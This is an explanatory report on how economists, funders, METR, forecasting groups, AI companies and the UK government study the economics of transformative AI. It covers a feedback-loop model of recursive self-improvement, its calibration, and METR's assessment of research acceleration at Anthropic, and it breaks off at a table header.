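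Recent calls for proposals suggest that the funder's interest has grown. Its program for bringing people into AI risk work now lists the economics of AI as a field to build, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

The organization's global health side issued a much larger call for proposals in June 2026. The organization expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on preparing for transformative AI, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and said it did not want proposals for new AI tools (Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) summarizes the terms). Mousa (2026), in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, explained that global health philanthropy had usually assumed the future would resemble the past. The call covers economic outcomes as well as health. If a tenth of the minimum went to economists,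 they would receive more than three times the amount of the Stanford grants. The call also brings transformative AI to the side of the organization where several of its economists already work.

Coefficient Giving also funds economics research outside AI. It and the Sloan Foundation lead a group of funders offering $250,000 for research on the economic return to research and development (University at Albany's *Alfred P. Sloan Foundation*). Better estimates of those returns could help forecasters, whose models depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

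### Two weeks at Stanford

The summer course grew out of one on economic theory that Trammell had run at Oxford in 2022 and 2023 for people interested in effective altruism. Trammell and Zach Mazlish, a doctoral student in economics at Oxford, announced the new version early in 2025. They planned to cover claims that AI would speed up growth or displace workers, and what to do if those claims seemed likely to be true. Tuition was free.

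The organizers advertised the course before they knew how much money they would have. Applications closed on February 21, and applicants were to hear by March 7 whether they had a place or the course was cancelled. Help with housing and travel also depended on funding. The $165,000 grant is dated that March. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Transformative AI Summer Program*, the grant came through a call for work that builds capacity to deal with risks from AI, and the funder expected mostly graduate students from American universities. In August, 48 students came from around the world, so the grant came to about $3,400 per student.

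Of the 48 students, 32 were doing or about to start doctorates in economics, 13 were researchers or research assistants at universities and think tanks, two were undergraduates, and one was a doctoral student in computer science. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives these numbers and the full syllabus. After an optional weekend review of basic growth economics, the students had two 90-minute lectures every weekday from August 18 to 29, 30 hours in all. Trammell gave most of the lectures.

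The first week started with models in which machines take over tasks one by one, and with evidence on how AI had affected workers so far. Brynjolfsson lectured on the "productivity J-curve". When a major technology arrives, companies spend time and money reorganizing and retraining, and official statistics mostly fail to count the results as investment. If a company moves ten of its hundred employees from serving customers to redesigning how it works, its measured output may fall by 10% even though it is building something valuable, and the benefits show up years later. Weak productivity figures today therefore don't rule out large gains from AI later, though they aren't evidence that such gains are coming.

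Trammell then covered what happens if machines take over production, research or both. The readings mixed academic papers by economists such as Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and William Nordhaus with work by the forecasters. For the lecture on automating research, students could read Eth and Davidson's review of software progress and the report on the size of a software intelligence explosion, which Davidson and Houlden had published that month. A separate lecture dealt with bottlenecks in automated research, eleven months before Trammell's Epoch report on parallelization.

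Anson Ho of Epoch gave two lectures on growth models based on scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The organizers presumably invited him because economists rarely learn about scaling laws in their own departments.

The second week also covered finance, AI safety, inequality, the governance of AI and how much weight to give future generations. Charles Jones and Thomas Houlden lectured on existential risk and growth. The basic tradeoff is that AI might make people much richer but might also kill them. Extra income is worth less the richer people already are, so someone with ten times today's average income has little reason to risk their life to double it. But if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, the value of those benefits would fall more slowly, which makes accepting some risk easier to justify.

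The lab reported that a large majority of students would strongly recommend the course. Students wanted more scheduled time to meet each other and share research ideas, and an introduction to AI to match the opening weekend on economics. They also asked for clearer links between the small effects of AI that economists can observe now and models of what much more capable AI might do. Those links would be hard to provide in a lecture, because GATE and the forecasters' other models also lack them.

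The course did not run in summer 2026. The lab gives no reason, though Trammell joined Epoch at about that time. The lab has posted most of the recordings and slides, which anyone may reuse, along with a form for people interested in a similar program. There is no public list of where the students went next.

### Economists suspend disbelief

On September 18 and 19, 2025, three weeks after the course ended, the National Bureau of Economic Research held a workshop on transformative AI, also at Stanford. Its organizers, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal, had written the draft agenda together. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the meeting, according to NBER. Authors had 20 minutes to present a paper, a discussant had 10, and questions took another 20.

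The organizers avoided the argument over whether such AI was coming. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI companies would succeed. He asked them to imagine millions of systems at least as capable as the best human minds in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast, and to work out what that would mean for their own subjects. This was a good way to get skeptics to contribute, but it also means that the papers are not evidence that economists had come to expect such AI.

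The introduction names no authors from the staff of Epoch, Forethought or Open Philanthropy. Korinek had the closest tie to these organizations, through his papers with Davidson. Golub had recommended to Epoch the research of Eduard Talamàs on changing relations between human and AI work, and Talamàs co-wrote a paper on how companies would reorganize. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group where Besiroglu had worked, and two colleagues wrote a comment on one of the papers (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025).

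Benjamin Jones, who had doubted Davidson's growth forecast in 2021, presented a paper on research and development. Even assuming unlimited AI intelligence, he found limits on the speed of innovation, because experiments, regulatory approval and adoption take time. He also found that AI able to help with many tasks matters more than AI that is brilliant at a few. For example, if a research project has ten steps of equal length, making one of them instant shortens the project by only 10%, whereas doubling the speed of all ten halves it. This continues the old disagreement about bottlenecks, but with less dispute about what AI can do, since someone could accept all the forecasters' claims about AI's abilities and still expect slower growth than they do.

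The Pascual Restrepo paper that Thompson and colleagues discussed is more favorable to fast growth and much less favorable to workers. Restrepo separates essential work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work, which it could do without. Once machines can do everything, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If $20,000 a year of computing can replace an accountant, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more than that.

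The workers' share of income then falls toward zero, even if people keep working and their wages hold steady, because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing. If computers did 99 times as much work as people at the same rate of pay, people would get 1% of the total. How workers fare would then depend mostly on who owns the computers and how governments tax them. Korinek and Benjamin Lockwood considered shifting taxes from wages to consumption, and later taxing autonomous AI systems directly.

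Charles Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. He started from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at roughly $10 million. It is calculated by scaling up what people would pay to avoid a small chance of death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. The right amount to spend is lower, because spending would remove only part of the risk and each additional dollar would achieve less than the one before.

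Jones concluded that the best amount to spend on safety is probably more than 1% of GDP a year, with a baseline estimate of 16%, or about $5 trillion for the US. The range is wide because no one knows much about the size of the risk or how well safety spending works, so 16% is hard to take seriously as a budget. The lower figure, about $300 billion for the US, is harder to dismiss.

Two of the papers relied more on measurement. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued that GDP misses many of the benefits of AI, including free services and better quality. This is a different problem from the missing chip exports that Epoch found a year later. Sam Manning and Tomas Aguirre estimated how well American workers could cope with losing their jobs to AI. They found that many of the most exposed workers are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million highly exposed workers, mainly in clerical and administrative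 jobs, are not. Their paper is the most informative about people who might need help soon, and it depends least on the assumption of superhuman AI.

### What came out of the meetings

The clearest result of the NBER workshop is a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. NBER lists sixteen studies in it, which the University of Chicago Press is publishing with the discussants' comments. NBER does not allow policy recommendations, so the book compares possible policies without endorsing any. NBER's 2019 volume on the economics of AI mostly considered systems built for narrow tasks.

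The summer course contributed to one chapter, but probably not much. Aguirre presented the unfinished study with Manning there in August, a month before the workshop. The course did not produce the paper, which the two had already started, but students may have improved it.

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, held a workshop on economic scenarios in September 2025. It held another in Washington in 2026, with more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Its co-founder Anna Yelizarova also wrote about AI's effects across borders for a collection of essays from the Stanford lab, described in Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who had analyzed the market power of AI companies for the NBER, contributed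 to the same collection.

In July 2026 Agrawal helped organize a public statement on the need to understand the economics of transformative AI. More than 200 economists and AI figures signed it, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The signers disagreed about what AI would do. The Logic reported that Acemoglu expects little effect on productivity any time soon, while Charles Jones thinks AI could greatly speed up growth. Despite his doubts about productivity, Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

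Hires are harder to trace. Basil Halperin and Trammell were both research assistants on the draft agenda in 2024. Halperin was working with Davidson by March 2025, before the summer course and both September workshops. Houlden had also joined that collaboration before he lectured at Stanford.

Trammell's move to Epoch is the best candidate for a move that the Stanford course helped bring about. Ho taught in Trammell's course in August 2025, Trammell appeared on Epoch's podcast in October, and by the following summer the two were working together on the Nvidia report. The course may have helped, but Trammell had known the forecasters' work for years, and Epoch had used his survey of growth theory long before the course.

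## Economists at METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has economists on its technical staff. One of them, Tom Cunningham, came from OpenAI's Economic Research team, where he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. Before that he was an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter and an assistant professor at the IIES, an economics institute in Stockholm. He has a doctorate in economics from the London School of Economics. According to METR's page *Tom Cunningham*, he works on benchmarks, models of how AI speeds up AI research, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

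Parker Whitfill listed MIT as his affiliation in August 2025 and METR a year later. He had already worked with forecasters, estimating the returns to AI research with Anson Ho of Epoch. Joel Becker is a borderline case, because Becker's publications use economists' methods but don't indicate training in economics. Becker was lead author of METR's 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools slowed them down. In a survey Becker published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

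METR tests what models can do today, but it also has to judge how dangerous later models might be. In an informal update on their research (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill explained that METR needs forecasts of AI capabilities to assess risk, and so wants to know whether progress will speed up. METR (2025) had also planned to study how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities.

Economists are used to inferring productivity from imperfect data. Anthropic, for example, cited a staff survey in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

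Even someone who answers honestly may measure the wrong speedup. Suppose an engineer codes for four hours a day and writes documentation for four, and AI doubles the speed of coding only. The old day's work now takes six hours, so the engineer does it 1.33 times as fast. But the engineer may then code for six hours and document for two. Without AI, that work would have taken 14 hours, which suggests a speedup of 1.75 times. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that the gain in value lies between the two figures. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, which looks lower if they price what people buy now instead of what people bought before prices changed.

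Whitfill gave his personal apps as an example. He can now build them far faster, but they were not worth building before AI, so the extra value is probably small. Toby Ord criticized the economists' assumptions about how people value different tasks. They acknowledged the simplification but replied that their main result also holds under broader assumptions, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*.

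### The Elasticity Institute

Cunningham and Whitfill wrote their main paper on AI progress, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with seven economists from outside METR. A version was out by July 2026, and the latest is dated September 15. All nine economists belong to the Elasticity Institute, which the investment firm Paradigm described in August as a "recently-formed group of economists". Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* is a web game based on the paper, in which the player runs an AI company and tries to set off an acceleration.

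Every member of the institute has a post elsewhere, so it looks more like a network of co-authors than an employer. Phil Trammell lists affiliations with both Stanford and Epoch. Basil Halperin, of the University of Virginia, had worked with Tom Davidson, and Cheryl Wu, of Yale, had written for Epoch's newsletter. The other four are Lukas Althoff at Stanford, Brian Jabarian at Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Koh at Columbia and Arjun Ramani at MIT. Ho, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek commented on the paper.

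In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) thank METR for administrative and financial support and Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, for hosting them. They give no amounts and name no other funder. METR therefore got the help of seven more economists without hiring them, much as Forethought had with its co-authors.

### Adding up the feedback loops

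Cunningham and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" in their paper's title but mostly avoid it afterward, because people use it for everything from AI helping its developers at all to AI doing all of their work. They ask instead whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, speeding up even when human labor, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. As in Forethought's models, fully automating AI research does not guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

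They draw AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a feedback loop to find its strength, and if there are several loops, they add the strengths.

The simplest version has two loops. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, because researchers build on earlier ideas but have already used up the easiest ones. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, and that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable. The result then depends on how useful capable AI is to researchers:

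| Extra improvements found when AI is 1% more capable | Loop through AI | Both loops | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 | Slows down |
| 0.3% | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.0 | Stays steady |
| 0.5% | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.4 | Speeds up |

The dividing line is 1 because once algorithms are twice as good, researchers must find twice as much improvement per year to keep the same percentage growth. With a total of 1.4, they find about 2.6 times as much, so the growth rate rises by about a third with every doubling. With a total of 0.8, the growth rate falls by 13% with every doubling.

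The method makes it easy to add further loops. For example, more capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. When several things can accumulate like this, a simple sum is not enough, so Cunningham and colleagues use the general condition that Davidson and colleagues worked out for networks of research fields. They leave these economic loops out of their calibration because including them would mean estimating five more elasticities, and because they expect the loops to work more slowly.

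Any of the elasticities can change. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, unless AI also starts improving the other process. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think there will probably be "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

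AI progress might also accelerate only in abilities that help with AI research. AI could become extremely good at optimizing code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at the work that makes up most of the economy. Forecasters often treat progress in these two areas as a single question. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, published a scenario with 50% economic growth in 2032. The scenario assumes that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers and that work only people can do contributes very little to output. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* contrasts this with the economists' model, in which automating AI research need not have a large effect on the economy.

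### A threshold of 15%

For the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on this index.

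The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes computing power as well as people. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. Research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Judging by Epoch's data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point, or nearer 17% if each point compounds on the last.

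Nobody has measured how much each point adds to productivity, so the paper makes a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. In a survey for Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about that much over 16 points, so the paper uses 9% as its estimate. At 15% per point, the same progress would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

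Some likely errors make the 9% figure too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends on computing power for experiments as well as engineers' work. The survey was also about a different model from the one used to count the 16 points.

But a two-year average is a poor guide to the present if most of the gain is recent. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure has probably been rising. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

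The threshold itself is just as uncertain. The paper uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, become three times as efficient each year. It also lists newer estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho. Putting these into the formula and leaving everything else unchanged gives quite different thresholds:

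| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models (Gundlach) | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (Ho, 2024) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development (Whitfill) | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development (Ho, 2026) | 7% |

The last estimate puts the threshold below 9%, which reverses the conclusion. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore a weak reason for reassurance, and Cunningham and Whitfill themselves called it "very loose" and a first draft. The method should remain useful after the numbers are out of date, because it shows which measurements would change the conclusion.

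Some of the evidence on those measurements favors a slowdown. In July 2026, Cunningham and three colleagues at METR tested AI agents on training NanoGPT more efficiently, a task Trammell also proposed. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup and kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run. The test also varied how much METR spent rather than how many agents worked together, so it does not answer Trammell's question of when extra agents stop helping.

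Progress may also depend on continued growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved mostly in ways that help very large training runs. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips might discover excellent algorithms that it could not use. An appendix to the economists' paper gives a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms for large runs because companies kept making the runs larger, and they might look for different ones if computing power stopped growing.

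In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether larger models also require larger experiments.

### What the economists want AI companies to publish

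Better answers would require data from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly the companies' algorithms are improving, how the companies divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and how many technical advances come from AI. There is no public data on what companies spend running AI systems for their own research.

They also propose experiments in which a company randomly gives some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compares their progress. That would be expensive, so a cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would double the pace, computing power is the bottleneck, and AI researchers would make little progress without more of it.

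A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI speeds up research and its forecasts for a future model.

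METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year.

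Much less of the data reached the public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and to avoid helping competitors it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. This is the part of their model for which the economists most need numbers. So the assessment partly met the economists' request. METR could see the data, but outside economists probably still can't recalculate the 15% threshold or the 9% estimate.

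A doubling in pace also doesn't show that the two loops add up to more than 1. If they added up to 0.8 and AI suddenly made research twice as productive, the pace of progress would double at first and then gradually fall. The economists' test is about what would happen if the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed, but Anthropic has been adding both.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by 46%, while also doubling the computing power for their experiments speeds it up by 100%. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic had good reason to add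 computing power as its researchers became more productive, and that counting that added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

This objection to the 80% figure is sound if the aim is to predict what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips. It matters less for predicting what Anthropic will do next. If the company buys more chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, the extra computing power is part of one of the economic loops that the calibration left out.

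The data are also skewed toward tasks with clear answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that companies train models specifically on problems a computer can check, so progress on those problems may not carry over to the rest of research. He cites a study from summer 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers submitted to a leading conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses and recognizing when an approach had failed. This fits the economists' distinction between narrow and broad abilities, but it doesn't rule out a narrow acceleration, which might be enough to matter for METR's purposes.

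METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts first led Open Philanthropy to economics and who now works at METR, also thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

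### Economists as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute brings in economists both to design surveys and to answer them. Its researchers wrote *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale School of Management, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper's survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies, research institutions and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate forecasting records, and 401 members of the public.

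Some of the economists study AI or technological change. Others are prominent in the profession, including Nobel laureates and members of the Clark Center's panel of leading US economists. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for differences between the respondents and the groups it sampled.

Respondents first gave the probability that each of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run a research laboratory with some supervision and finish coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic jobs around the house. In the rapid one, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. The groups hardly differed on the two combined:

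| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI specialists | 62% |
| Economists | 61% |
| General public | 59% |
| Superforecasters | 55% |

Experts and superforecasters had disagreed more in an earlier pilot study, which METR published in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, compared with 8% for superforecasters.

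Some of these views may already be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the companies' own reports, note that by April 2026, two months after the institute's survey closed, leading models generally beat people who were given 8 to 40 hours to solve optimization problems. The upper end of that range, five working days, is the length of the coding tasks in the moderate scenario for 2030. But the models still failed at most complex debugging problems, and the scenario also includes robots.

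Economists expected much less change in the economy than in AI. Their forecasts imply growth of about 2.5% a year, which would make US output $43.7 trillion in 2050. In the rapid scenario they predicted 3.5%, which would make it $54.7 trillion. The difference is large, but US growth has averaged more than 3.5% over a decade before, most recently in 1992–2001. Even the top of their 80% range for 2050, 7% a year, is far below the 30% that Davidson and Epoch had discussed.

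Their reasons were that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that data centers and power plants take years to build, and that an aging population and trade wars would hold growth back. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

These reasons explain slow growth in 2030 better than in 2050. In the rapid scenario, companies would by 2050 have had 20 years to use robots that do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Trammell and Korinek argue that automating all of production would speed up growth. The economists' median forecast doesn't show whether they expect law, politics or scarce resources to prevent that, or whether they didn't follow the scenario to its conclusion.

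The economists expected larger effects on workers and wealth. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. They thought this share would fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, with AI causing roughly half of the decline, or about ten million lost jobs. The Congressional Budget Office projects a share of 62.2%. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, as they last did in 1939.

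The groups disagreed most clearly over policy. A program guaranteeing everyone a job was supported by 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists. The public was also more supportive of a universal basic income (47.9%) than economists were (37.4%). Economists predicted that a universal basic income would reduce labor force participation by two percentage points.

More economists supported retraining programs (71.8%) than any other policy. They predicted that retraining would bring 2.76 million more people into the labor force in the rapid scenario, but saw only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it. Their labor force estimate may be too optimistic. Jordan Canedy, of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Julian Jacobs, of Google DeepMind, studied an earlier US program that retrained workers threatened by automation and found that it had not led people to change jobs.

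## Competition for economists from AI companies and governments

Technology companies were hiring economists in large numbers long before AI companies did. Athey and Luca (2019), in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, reported that Amazon had hired more than a hundred in five years and employed more economists with doctorates than the largest university department. But tech economists mostly worked on problems like pricing and platform design, so Amazon was not looking for people who wanted to forecast AI. From 2024 on, AI companies built teams to study the same subject as the forecasting organizations, and in 2026 the British government did too. However, Epoch AI's first big loss of staff was to a startup that its own employees founded.

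### Epoch's growth modelers leave for Mechanize

In April 2025, a month after Epoch published GATE, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do people's jobs, starting with office work. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and the other two planned to stay for about another month. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that Besiroglu and "three other employees" had left to create the company, which would make four people. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) does not name the three.

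The founders described their market as "absurdly large", since workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide. They were acting on an argument they had already made as researchers in GATE, where the planner spends a quarter of world output on AI for much the same reason.

They had also done much of Epoch's work on growth, including the 2023 review and a large part of GATE, which Potlogea and Ho were left to defend. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) still described GATE as the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that Epoch knew of. Epoch's plans for 2026 included neither of the next steps, which would be to calibrate the model with real data and to adjust its equations until it gave realistic predictions.

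Epoch as a whole kept growing. It spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than in 2024, and had 21 full-time staff. It published 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than the year before, but ten times as many newsletter issues. The departures may explain some of the drop in long reports, though Epoch said it had moved to shorter pieces because AI was developing quickly.

Much of the criticism was personal. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. The more serious complaint was that donors worried about AI risk had funded researchers who were now using what they had learned to speed AI up. Some critics added that forecasting groups would find it harder to hire people with varied views about AI, because colleagues and funders would trust such hires less.

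Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down. He also said Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic thought "meaningfully" was too open to interpretation, but nobody produced evidence that the company had reused Epoch's work. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was neutral on whether advancing AI was good for society and was "not a company incubator". He said Epoch might negotiate a fair price with staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

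The founders' views were already known, and most of Epoch's research was public, so a rival startup could have used it too. Trust is harder to judge from outside, but Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, evidently did not lose confidence, since it made its largest grant to Epoch 18 months later.

Besiroglu's defense of Mechanize's aim of automating all work was weaker. He said automation could raise wages because people would be more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform, but there would be no such roles if Mechanize succeeded. He also said that people live on rents, dividends and welfare as well as wages, but such income helps only those who own property or can count on the government.

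### The economists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI already had an economic research team in 2024, within a group that studied whether the world was ready for very capable AI. When OpenAI disbanded that group in October, the economists moved under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, as Fortune (2024) reported. Chatterji is on leave from Duke University. Tom Cunningham has since left the team for METR, and Pamela Mishkin, who led it for a time, left in May 2026.

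Google DeepMind started later, with a more speculative brief. In January 2026 it was looking for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London, according to Business Today (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Google DeepMind advertised for a Director of AGI Economics to ask what would still be scarce after AGI and who would hold wealth and power. The director would build a team and simulate whole economies, including with models of many interacting agents. Alex Imas announced in May that he had taken the job, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026).

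Imas, of the University of Chicago, was one of three prominent professors the companies had hired since that month, according to the Washington Post report *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). The other two, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia, went to Anthropic. Korinek had advised the company since June 2025 as a member of a new council on AI's economic effects (UVA Darden, 2025).

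The forecasters had relied on Jones and Korinek more than on almost any other academics, and the two were soon publishing on the forecasters' subject at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three assumptions about AI. Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economists don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

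Even the extreme scenario has slower growth than GATE's default run, in which the world economy grows 23% in 2027. One reason is that Anthropic's model leaves out robots and any effect of AI on physical tasks. Research speeds up only a little because it still depends on physical work, and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. It therefore cannot produce the explosive growth in Korinek's paper with Davidson, and the economists say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

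### The UK's AI Economics Institute

The British government set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026 as a joint body of the Treasury and the science and technology department. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A director and a chief economist will run it, and its staff will be civil servants and economists hired from outside. The institute also commissions outside research, so economists can work for it without joining. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it is modelled on the AI Security Institute, where Davidson used to work.

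Half of the AI Economics Institute's job is to gather evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth. The other half is modeling, which overlaps directly with the work of Epoch and Forethought. The institute wants models that connect the development and adoption of AI to the whole economy, which is close to what GATE does. Much like GATE's reviewers before it, the institute criticizes existing models for depending on untested assumptions, including how easily one kind of work substitutes for another and how quickly workers change jobs.

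### Pay, data and freedom to publish

OpenAI's advertisement for an economist offers $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity. The job is aimed at people with up to five years' experience after a doctorate, so OpenAI is competing for early-career economists whom Epoch might otherwise attract. The bottom of that range is above the $250,000 that Epoch offers its best-paid senior researchers. Paying five economists the middle of OpenAI's range would cost about $1.6 million a year, almost a third of Epoch's total spending in 2025.

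| Employer | Posted pay | Data | Publishing | University ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
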